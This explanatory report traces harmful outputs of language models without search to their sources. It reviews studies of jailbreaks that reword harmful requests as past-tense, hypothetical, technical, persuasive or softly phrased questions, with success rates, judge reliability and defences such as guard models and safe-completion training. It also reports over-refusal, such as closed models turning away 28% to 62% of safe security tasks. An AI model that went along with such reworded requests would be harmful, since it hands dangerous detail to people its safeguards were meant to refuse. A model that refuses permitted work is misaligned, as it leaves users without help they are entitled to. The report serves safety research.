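# Sources of harmful outputs in language models without search

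## What a language model without search draws on

A large language model is a statistical program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them partly as reference books, to look up facts or get something explained. A model can produce harmful answers, such as instructions for making a weapon or medical advice that injures the person who follows it. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and the training usually works.

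A language model without search draws only on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its prompt, the text that the user and the operator of the service give it. Any dangerous detail in its answer that is not in the prompt came from the weights. Many chatbots can now search the web, and a harmful answer from one of them may repeat a page it found. Models without search are therefore the simplest setting for tracing a harmful answer to its causes, because a researcher can change one part of the training or one part of the prompt and see whether the answers change.

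### From training text to an answer

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that might come next. The units are actually tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It never consults a list of facts. The model can state the capital of Australia if its weights give "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is". Stored knowledge here means whatever a model can state without first receiving a text that contains it.

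The weights get their values in two stages, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. The model gains knowledge as a by-product, because predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some chemistry. A pretrained model makes a poor assistant because it is trained to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to respond to people. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with good responses, and refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that its developers judge harmful, often with the help of a second model that grades the responses.

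A common view, called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and post-training only changes how the model presents it. "Alignment" here means making a model behave as its developers intend. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) offers evidence for this view. In a restricted domain, training a pretrained model on a few hundred wrong answers raised its accuracy more than training it on thousands of right ones. Wrong answers to some questions can hardly teach a model the right answers to others, so the right answers must already have been in the weights, but the model was choosing plausible-sounding wrong ones instead.

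The superficial alignment hypothesis goes too far as a general claim. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call it "at best, an over-simplification". In their experiments, performance in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as they added post-training examples, and suitable post-training also made models better at taking in new knowledge. The hypothesis holds up better for refusals. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compared aligned models with pretrained models that had received only the shallow part of the alignment changes. The shallow part accounted for much but not all of the effect of alignment, especially on tests of safety and toxic language. If refusal is largely a shallow change that leaves knowledge intact, rewording a request or training the model a little further may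 be enough to bring that knowledge out.

Stored knowledge is also limited to what a model absorbed in pretraining, which is much less than everything that is true. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) points out that when the example responses used in instruction tuning contain facts that the pretrained model lacks, the tuning inadvertently pushes the model toward stating things that its weights do not support.

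### How much the weights hold

The best recent measure of stored knowledge comes from research on search agents, which are models that write their own search queries, read the results and then answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested six models that people use as search agents, with all their tools switched off, on questions from four benchmarks. One was BrowseComp, whose questions normally require a person to visit many web pages. The instructions told each model to rely on its own knowledge and to make its best guess when uncertain. A judge model, meaning a language model or classifier that labels answers, compared each reply with the reference answer. Each model had four tries per question, and the question counted as answered correctly if any try was correct.

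Across the 24 pairings of model and benchmark, the models solved 20.4% to 62.0% of the questions, averaging 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of a Chinese-language counterpart. According to The Decoder's news article on the work, *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the models achieve a large part of their benchmark scores before any search.

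A control experiment makes it unlikely that lucky guesses or a lenient judge explain such scores. Fan and colleagues had people write 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the new ones were no harder to research. The models did badly because the facts were too recent and too obscure to be in their weights.

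The figures have several limitations. Allowing four tries inflates the score of a model that gives a different guess each time, and one of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, tests expert reasoning as much as recall. DeepSeek V4 answered with its reasoning mode off, which may have lowered its score. The share also depends heavily on the questions. On another benchmark, DiscoBench, The Decoder reported that removing search cut Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's score from 43.1% to 2.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 40.8% to 19.9%. None of these benchmarks was designed to collect dangerous questions, so they do not measure how much hazardous material the weights hold, though they make it plausible that the weights hold a good deal of it wherever the training text contained it.

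### Questions and orders

People get information out of a model mainly by asking it a question or telling it to produce something. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) illustrates the difference with "Who wrote this song" and "Translate the song". In the paper's sample of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations from 2025, information-seeking questions made up 31.4% of all prompts that asked for anything, and imperatives made up 28.0%. Most of the rest were indirect requests, such as sentence fragments or text pasted in without instructions.

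People sometimes phrase an instruction as a question, as in "Can you translate this song?" Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by purpose rather than grammar, and found that 49% were Asking (seeking information or advice), 40% were Doing (wanting some output or task done) and 11% expressed views or feelings. The classifier instructions in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) give "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of Doing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that health, finance and how-to queries leaned toward Asking, while programming and writing leaned toward Doing.

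A question and an order can call for nearly the same content. For example, a thorough answer to "How did medieval masons lift heavy stones?" would contain much of what is needed to answer "Write instructions for building a medieval treadwheel crane." The model draws on the same stored knowledge for both. On a dangerous subject, the form of the request can matter a great deal, because refusal training may have covered one form better than the other.

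### Three meanings of "source"

The "source" of a harmful output can mean where its dangerous detail came from, either the model's weights or a text in the prompt. It can also mean the trigger, which is whatever made the model answer when it could have refused. Or it can mean the training stage responsible, whether pretraining, refusal training or some later round.

These questions can have different answers for the same output. Suppose a model refuses to explain how a poison works when asked directly, but explains it when asked how a poisoner in history used it. No document is present, so the content came from the weights, where pretraining put it. The historical wording triggered the answer, because refusal training covered the direct request but not the historical one. "The model learned it from the internet" and "the safety training failed" would both be true, but they suggest different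 remedies. A developer could remove the texts from the pretraining data or extend the refusal training to more wordings.

When a document is present, it may supply the dangerous content itself, or it may contain nothing dangerous but make the model more likely to output dangerous content already in its weights.

### Being able to answer, and answering

Some harmful answers are correct, such as accurate directions for making a weapon, and the harm comes from what the asker or somebody else does with them. A model can give these answers only if it has the knowledge. Other harmful answers are false and hurt a person who asked in good faith, such as a parent who gets the wrong dose for a child's medicine. These often arise because the model lacks the knowledge and answers anyway.

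For correct but dangerous answers, a simple piece of bookkeeping keeps the causes apart:

P(harmful answer) = P(model is able) × P(model answers, given that it is able)

In an invented example, a model has the knowledge to answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions. When a user asks plainly, it answers 5% of those 60 and refuses the rest, which gives 3 harmful answers. When the user rewords the questions, it answers 50% of the same 60, which gives 30. Rewording does not add to the model's knowledge, so the tenfold increase comes entirely from fewer refusals. A developer could bring the count back down to 3 by restoring the refusals, or by removing so much knowledge that the model can answer only 6 of the 100 questions.

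The formula treats every answer as all or nothing, but real answers often fall in between. A model may give a vague outline that helps nobody, or four correct steps and one wrong one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a grader for this problem. (A jailbreak is a way of changing a request to get past a model's refusals.) Their grader gives a refusal zero. Any other response gets the average of two marks from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. A confident response with little detail might get 0.75 for being convincing and 0.25 for being specific, which averages to 0.5.

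This kind of grading only partly solves the problem of errors, since a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. A wrong answer to a dangerous question may be useless to a would-be attacker, or it may injure someone by accident, and the formula doesn't account for either case.

Evaluators can also misuse the formula by treating its two factors as independent. The arithmetic is always correct if the second factor covers only the questions the model is able to answer, but evaluators go wrong when they change the wording and assume that the model's ability is unchanged. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption with 37 jailbreak methods. They applied the methods to 313 forbidden requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to be a drop in ability. They also applied the methods to harmless exam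 questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers.

In the invented example, a rewording that also cut the answerable questions from 60 to 40 would produce 20 harmful answers instead of 30. How far this applies to plain rewordings is uncertain. Souly and colleagues saw the damage to a model's abilities most clearly with methods that disguise a request in an unusual encoding. Rephrasing a request as an ordinary question should leave those abilities mostly intact.

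### Measuring harmful rates

To measure a model's harmful rate, researchers run it on a set of harmful requests and have a judge model label each answer as safe or unsafe. The harmful rate is the share labeled unsafe, but companies usually publish the share labeled safe. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76%, against 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The harmful rate therefore fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%, though the card calls the improvement slight. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so companies also test for needless refusals. Anthropic's July 2026 account of Claude Opus 5 reports both measures.

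The measured rate of harmful outputs depends on the requests in the test set and the model's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test set built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters and other safeguards its products use, so the scores describe the model itself. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys and capability at the highest. There are good reasons for both choices, but the two results can't simply be multiplied together because they describe the model in different conditions.

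The judge is another source of error. Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with five human raters on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that searches the answer for common refusal phrases, and counts everything else as a success, overrated the harmfulness of responses by 0.48 on average. Their own grader was off by about 0.01. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) used three judge models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately, and counted an answer as unsafe when at least two flagged it. They judged accuracy separately from harm, so an answer could be correct without counting as unsafe.

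Their work also shows why a refusal is hard to interpret. The model Phi-4 declined to answer a question about a violent crime, saying the subject was inappropriate. When the researchers supplied unrelated documents about gardening, it declined again, this time because the documents did not contain the answer. A judge would mark both responses as safe, but only the first reflects safety training. The model might have answered the second time if it had been given the right document.

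To measure how documents affect a model's answers, researchers need a no-retrieval baseline, which is the result for the same model and questions with no documents supplied. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tells the model to answer from them. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked the same harmful questions without documents, with documents as the only permitted basis for an answer, and with permission to use both the documents and the model's own knowledge. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of questions both with and without documents, the documents have not changed the total. If the rate is 20% with documents but 5% without, something about the documents has raised it, but researchers cannot tell from the baseline alone whether the documents supplied the harmful content or led the model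 to reveal knowledge it already had.

Documents can also lower the figure. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues let models search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the correct answer. The average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The weights had not changed, but the models stopped giving answers they could give without search. If something similar happens with dangerous questions, a model with useless documents in its prompt will look safer than it is, and an evaluator without a no-search baseline will have no way to notice.

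## Harmful requests reworded as questions about facts

A language model that refuses to write instructions for a crime will sometimes describe the same crime in detail when a user asks how people committed it in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, measured how often this rewording works on models with no documents to draw on.

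### The past-tense experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm, including malware, fraud, harassment and disinformation. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 20 versions of each request as a question about the past. A harmless example is changing "Write a guide to making cheese" to "How did people make cheese?" The attack succeeded on a request if at least one of the 20 versions drew an unsafe answer.

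GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and Llama-3 70B labeled it safe or unsafe. A simple rule-based check was a third measure. The table shows the percentage of the 100 requests on which the attack succeeded, based on GPT-4's ratings in every column except the last.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense (Llama-3 70B as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
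| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |

Llama-3 8B ran with an extra instruction to avoid unsafe answers, which may explain its low figures. R2D2 is a research model trained to withstand one automated attack, but this did not protect it here. The two o1 models, OpenAI's first to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, did about as badly as GPT-4o.

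The success rate over twenty tries overstates how well a single question works, but the first rewording alone still succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, compared with 1% for direct requests. The success rate often leveled off after about ten tries.

All three judges recorded a rise in successes for every model, but they disagreed about its size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 70B counted fewer than half as many successes as GPT-4 did. The rule-based check is the least trustworthy judge, because it counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as successes, while both language models counted 1%.

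The researchers also tried an older attack, which adds a string of characters that an algorithm has optimized to prevent refusals. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, it succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense questions succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Questions, technical wording and persuasion

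Rewriting an order as a question about the past changes both its grammatical form and the time it refers to. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested the change of form alone. Their benchmark contains 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 subjects, all phrased as orders. They rewrote every order in 20 other ways and gave the rewritten requests to eight models. A judge model they had trained on human labels counted an answer as compliance if it substantially helped with the unsafe request, even if it also included warnings or an apology.

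Plain questions did not raise compliance much in any of the eight models. GPT-4o and Llama-3 8B complied 2 percentage points more often with questions than with orders, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 7B complied 1 point less often. These differences represent fewer than ten answers out of 440 and could easily be chance. Vicuna complied 8 points less often with questions, OpenChat 11 points less and Mistral 13 points less.

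Both experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3 8B. Rewording orders as questions changed the share of requests that drew harmful answers by at most 2 percentage points, while asking about the past raised it from about zero to 88%, 74% and 27%, respectively. The two experiments used different sets of requests, and the past-tense test allowed 20 tries, but neither difference is likely to explain such a wide gap. The question form therefore contributes little, and most of the effect must come from distancing the act from the person asking. Future-tense questions also create some distance, which fits their intermediate results.

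Technical vocabulary had a clearer effect. When Xie and colleagues rewrote the orders using technical terms, compliance rose in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Persuasive rewrites raised it by more in most of the models. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain orders and about 90% of those that came with a logical argument for answering. The gains were smaller for Mistral and OpenChat, which already complied with about two-thirds of the plain orders. Persuasive versions also add a reason or a claim about the asker, so they test the effect of wording less cleanly than a change of tense does.

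A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety*, reran the benchmark on newer open models with a short phrase added before each original request. An instruction to answer as a rigorous expert raised compliance by about 40% in Qwen 2.5 models and 18% in Llama 3.1 models, relative to each model's baseline. The same instruction lowered compliance by 30% in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the other eight phrases lowered it by roughly similar amounts. The effect of an expert tone evidently depends on how the developer trained the model.

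*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that engineering and management language raised compliance in all five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models it covers. The models never helped with exploiting migrants, but they complied with 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers, which the prompts presented as workplace management. The paper attributes this gap mainly to technical framing. But the effect of wording is hard to isolate here because the acts themselves differ. Monitoring workers is often legal, unlike exploiting migrants, and the models may have been responding to that difference.

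### Historical, academic and learner-style wording on newer models

The past-tense attack still works on many models from 2025. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11 models, using a different set of 100 requests and trying each once. The attack succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o, close to the 57% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found on a first try. Among newer models, it succeeded on 45% of requests to GPT-5, 61% to OpenAI's o3 and 73% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average across all 11 models was 57%.

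GPT-5 was therefore somewhat more resistant to reworded requests than GPT-4o, but far less resistant to them than to most other attacks. Requests in cipher succeeded on 3% of tries with GPT-5, and requests inside nested fictional scenes on 5%. With o3, none of the seven other attacks succeeded on more than 8% of tries. Those attacks are easier to recognize, and developers have had years to train models against them.

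These numbers probably overstate the danger. The judge saw only the answer, not the request, and was told to count as harmful any information that might help with a prohibited activity. That could include an accurate description of how a historical fraud worked. Xu and colleagues warn that meeting this criterion does not show that an answer was correct or usable.

Other small changes of grammar have similar effects. In *Friend or Foe*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests in five ways and tried each version once. Direct requests to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded at most 4% of the time. Putting the request in the past tense raised this to between 45% and 72%, depending on the model and the set of requests. Asking how other people do the thing succeeded 22% to 50% of the time, and using the passive voice succeeded 30% to 51% of the time. The two strongest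 versions asked about a hypothetical case, which reached 82% on DeepSeek-R1, or asked why the act succeeds and then requested a typical example, which reached 80%. The request for an example weakens the comparison because it is another way of asking for the original content.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Efficient Jailbreak Method Exploiting LLMs' Helpfulness*, hid harmful aims in questions a learner might ask. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote requests from three standard test sets in 11 styles, including curiosity and fear, and found that changing the style alone could get safety-trained models to give unsafe answers.

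*SciIntBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. On average, they refused 79.4% of the requests that named the misconduct most openly and 28.3% of those that disguised it most. The disguised requests resembled the way researchers justify questionable practices to themselves, so people who aren't trying to attack a model might well write them. Newer models mostly refused more than older ones from the same company, but the gap between open and disguised wording remained.

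*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) is the most careful test of how wording affects a 2026 model's answers. Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, one that implied its aim, one that stated it plainly and one that stated it bluntly. Two language models checked that the three versions had the same aim, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Given eight tries at every version, Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the requests that implied their aim at least once, compared with 71 of the plain ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The main results also held for Qwen3-32B.

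Some rewordings do not have this effect. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote 52 sets of harmful requests in six Korean forms that differed in features such as politeness, authority and urgency. Three Qwen3 models gave no detectable unsafe answers without tools, and differences between the forms appeared only when the models could use tools. Changing the politeness or urgency of a request does not make its purpose harder to see, the way a historical or indirect question does.

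The newest closed models vary in how they handle risky requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on computer security tasks and found that some were more sensitive than others to what the user said about the context. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, so their developers had reduced the risk partly by turning away legitimate work. These were hands-on tasks with code, and the results may not predict how the same models respond to a question about history.

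The effect persisted in the leading models of 2025 and in open models of 2026, though newer releases improved somewhat. None of these studies ran the past-tense test on the strongest closed models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Gaps in refusal training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the attack works because the examples used in refusal training contain few past-tense requests. Developers cannot write an example for every possible wording, so they rely on the model to generalize, which it often does. For instance, refusal training in English carries over to other languages. The two researchers suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly across languages but has to represent past and present differently. They did not look inside the models to check this.

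They tested whether training on more examples would teach a model to refuse past-tense requests. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, paired each with a short refusal, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these together with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on the other 50 requests, which were not used in training. To measure over-refusal, they gave it 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

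| Refusals as a share of the added training data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on new requests, which is good evidence that a lack of such examples was a large part of the problem. However, every setting that stopped the attack completely or nearly so also caused many needless refusals. The 2% mixture struck a better balance, with a lower attack success rate than Llama-3 8B (24% against 27%) and far fewer needless refusals (6% against 19%).

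A model trained to refuse harmful questions about the past might also start refusing harmless ones, but the experiment has no separate figure for these. Karne measured a similar problem in a guard, a separate model that screens requests before the main model answers them. At first the guard caught only 24% of the held-out indirect requests that Gemma would answer. Training it on harmful requests in all three wordings raised that to 98%, but the guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, up from under 1%. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data, false alarms fell to 1.1% and the guard still caught 89%. A developer who wants to cover a new wording apparently needs harmless examples of it as well as harmful ones.

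The weaker effect of the future tense is harder to explain this way. With GPT-4 as the judge, the past tense succeeded more often than the future tense on every model, by 53% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If missing examples fully explain the gap, the refusal data must contain many more requests about the future than about the past. That is possible, because hypothetical scenarios are a common form of attack and developers may have trained against them. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, found that the past tense also works better than the future tense on image generators, and also suspects that the training examples are overwhelmingly in the present tense. Outsiders cannot check this for commercial models because their refusal data is private.

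Xie and colleagues point out that AdvBench, a widely used public test set of harmful requests, phrases every request as an order. A developer who measured progress on AdvBench alone would not have noticed a weakness to harmful requests phrased as questions.

Ding and colleagues tested the same idea in reverse, by training two small models to answer reworded questions. They wrote 500 everyday questions, on subjects such as baking cakes, in the five styles of their attack and trained the models on harmless answers. The attack's success rate rose from 56% to 100% on Qwen 2.5 and from 48% to 96% on Llama 3.1. The models seem to have learned to answer anything in those styles. But the researchers trained them heavily, for ten passes over the data, and did not train a comparison model on the same questions in ordinary wording. Earlier research had found that further training on harmless data can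 weaken refusals whatever the style of the data.

### A milder reading of the request

A model may also answer because it classifies the reworded request as harmless. Ding and colleagues gave four models a multiple-choice question about whether the user wanted to do something harmful, learn something in general, or learn how to defend against the harm. The models chose the harmful aim at least 99% of the time for the original requests, but chose general learning 94% to 99% of the time for 100 reworded requests.

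The researchers call this a misinterpretation, which is too strong. A person who saw only a sentence asking how criminals do something would probably also choose general knowledge, and would usually be right. The test shows that the rewording hides the asker's purpose, but it cannot show that the models missed evidence of it in the wording.

Karne looked inside Gemma for a similar effect. As a model processes a request, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers can find a direction in them along which harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. Requests scored lower on this measure of harm as their wording became softer. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version of each. The versions it answered scored lower than the blunt ones by 3.8 times the standard deviation among harmless requests. At every level of bluntness, the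 requests it answered scored well below those it refused. This is a correlation, and the score may reflect only part of what decides a refusal.

Soft wording works differently from some other jailbreaks. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes research by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately and that some attacks weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal remains. The model then answers a request that it still encodes as harmful. In Karne's results, softer wording lowered both signals.

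The o1 models behaved more like the first kind. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks, the summary of o1's reasoning mentioned that the question might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about history.

Telling a model to look for a harmful purpose should help if the purpose is hard to see but still detectable. Ding and colleagues instructed models to consider the user's true intent before answering and to decline if it was harmful, however the user had phrased the question. The success rate of their attack fell from 72% to 16% on GPT-4.1, from 78% to 12% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 86% to 55% on Qwen 2.5. On Qwen, refusals of legitimate questions that sound alarming rose from 4% to 16%. Xu and colleagues had less success using a second copy of each model as a filter, which they warned that requests might be meant to elicit harmful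 output. On average, the filters let through 75% of the past-tense questions. GPT-5 let through one about extortion on the grounds that its historical setting indicated "an academic or educational interest."

This account is compatible with the one about missing examples. A model trained mostly on blunt requests paired with refusals could easily learn to use bluntness as the sign of harm, and a softly worded harmful request would then score low on the model's internal measure of harm.

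### Whether the reworded request is the same request

Most people who ask how forgers worked in the eighteenth century are curious about history, and a model does nothing wrong by answering them. If rewording a harmful request makes it innocent, a high attack success rate may partly reflect appropriate answers. One way to test for this is to check whether the answer would satisfy the person who made the original request.

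Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave both language-model judges in the past-tense experiment the original request and the answer, but not the reworded question that had produced it. GPT-4's instructions reserved the top rating for answers that dealt with the original task comprehensively. Llama-3 70B's instructions required it to label an answer safe unless the answer gave specific details of what the original request had asked for. A general historical account should therefore have received neither the top rating from GPT-4 nor an unsafe label from Llama-3 70B. Llama-3 70B still labeled answers unsafe for 65 of the 100 requests to GPT-4o because it judged that they contained the forbidden material. Neither judge could confirm that the instructions in the answers would work in practice.

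Karne made the same check. Of the 344 requests that flipped from refused to answered when reworded, 297 (86%) got at least one answer that two separate graders rated harmful as a response to the original request. Human annotators rated nearly all of the answers to flipped requests harmful.

Rewording some requests as questions about the past changes what the user is asking for. A user who requests a false news story is asking for a finished text, while a user who asks how people wrote false news stories is asking for a description. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the attack nearly always succeeded on malware, fraud and economic harm, but succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that the latter subjects involve more obvious warning words. Another possible reason is that many of these requests are for a piece of writing, which a historical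 answer does not supply. The o1 models sometimes explained in general terms how to write an article instead of writing it, and the attack also worked less well on requests as specific as a poem about a particular event. When the harm comes from knowing how to do something, an answer about the past can contain all the harmful information.

One reason to treat a direct request for dangerous instructions differently from a historical question with the same answer is that different people may ask them. Suppose 500 people tell a model to write instructions for something dangerous, and 50 of them intend to use the instructions. Another 50,000 people ask how it was done in the past, and 50 of them have the same intention. The share of dangerous askers is 1 in 10 in the first group and 1 in 1,000 in the second, so each full answer to the historical question does a hundredth as much expected harm.

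This reason weakens once the rewording becomes widely known. If the 50 dangerous people whom the model refused all switch to the historical question, about 1 in 500 people asking it will be dangerous. The question still looks innocent, but the model now gives the instructions to all 100 people who mean to use them, so refusing the direct request no longer keeps the instructions from any of them.

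This matters more for some subjects than for others. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people whether a model should respond to seven questions that could have good or bad purposes. Most of the questions included an innocent reason for asking. About 57% favored responding to a question about how scammers obtain personal information, and 47% to one about how a burglar carried out a crime in the news. Only 23% favored responding to one about how hackers broke into a website, and 13% to one about how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory. The sample was small, and the researchers did not ask how much detail an answer should contain.

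Controlling how much detail a model gives may work better than controlling whether it answers. A model can explain who used a weapon, why, and what followed without explaining how to build it. Xu and colleagues mention such limited explanations as one way to handle ambiguous requests, and some developers now train models to judge the safety of the answer instead of the question. A limited explanation would satisfy most people curious about the history, and it would count as safe under the instructions given to Llama-3 70B.

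## Training a model to judge its answer rather than the question

When the purpose of a request is unclear, a model can still check whether its own answer would be dangerous. OpenAI adopted this idea with GPT-5 in 2025 as safe-completion training, which rewards a model for helping as much as it can without giving a harmful answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and compares it with refusal training. Both methods change how much of the model's knowledge reaches the user, without aiming to remove that knowledge from the weights.

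### Dual-use questions

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer fully and which to decline. This works well when a request is openly malicious. To illustrate how it fails, Yuan and colleagues use two prompts for o3, which OpenAI had trained this way, that both ask for the same technical details of a circuit for setting off fireworks from a distance. The first read like a terse engineering problem, and o3 answered it in full. The second opened by asking o3 to explain how to do it, and o3 refused in one sentence. o3's reasoning about the first prompt included a remark that internal knowledge would likely be enough, so the details probably came from its weights.

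Either prompt could have come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. Such questions are called dual-use because the same facts can serve harmless or harmful ends. Yuan and colleagues' examples include requests for a historical description of a bomb recipe and for help regaining access to an account, which could help someone break into another person's account. Many of the past-tense questions that models readily answered are dual-use by this definition.

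A rule based only on the prompt cannot distinguish between two people who type the same words. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, its developer must either turn away a technician or help a bomb-maker who asks the same question. Yuan and colleagues describe the same choice in virology, where a company can forbid the whole subject or accept that some answers will contain dangerous information. A partial answer avoids this choice if the danger is in the details, as it usually is with technical instructions. It helps less when the requested fact is itself dangerous, such as a private person's home address.

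### How the training works

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about written safety rules before answering. Every training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own rules about which answers are safe.

The first stage trains the model on examples. The developers add the relevant rules to a prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult them, and record its reasoning and its answer. A judge model that can see the rules discards any example with an unsafe answer. The developers then train on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply them from memory. Deliberative alignment told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training gives it three options:

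- answer directly, if the request is harmless
- give general guidance without operational detail, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden
- decline, with a short reason and some safer alternatives, if no part of the request is safe to fulfill

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, other models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The safety score, s, runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the rules to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

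r = h × s

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores would give a helpful but dangerous answer (1 + 0) the same reward as a safe but useless one (0 + 1). Multiplying them gives both answers a reward of zero. The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting another way to reach the user's goal. Without that credit, even a considerate refusal would earn almost no reward. SafeSearch, a method for training search agents, uses a similar reward.

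Suppose a model's rules forbid it to reveal how magicians appear to saw a person in half, and a user asks how the trick works. The trick is a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and the scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete building plans for the box | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview: the trick relies on a special box, misdirection and a well-rehearsed assistant; a magicians' club can teach the rest | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
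| The overview, plus a hint about where the assistant's legs go | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The overview earns the highest reward, so training would push the model toward it. But if a slightly more lenient grader gave the hint 0.8 for safety, the last answer would earn 0.64, more than the overview. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximize helpfulness while adhering strictly to the rules, but multiplying the scores allows extra helpfulness to make up for a minor violation. The resulting model's safety therefore depends on how sharply the safety score drops when an answer breaks a rule.

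OpenAI also had to rewrite its rules, under which a model refused any request that closely resembled one for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new rules, the decision depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can do this, but a general summary usually does not, so a model may, for example, give a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work.

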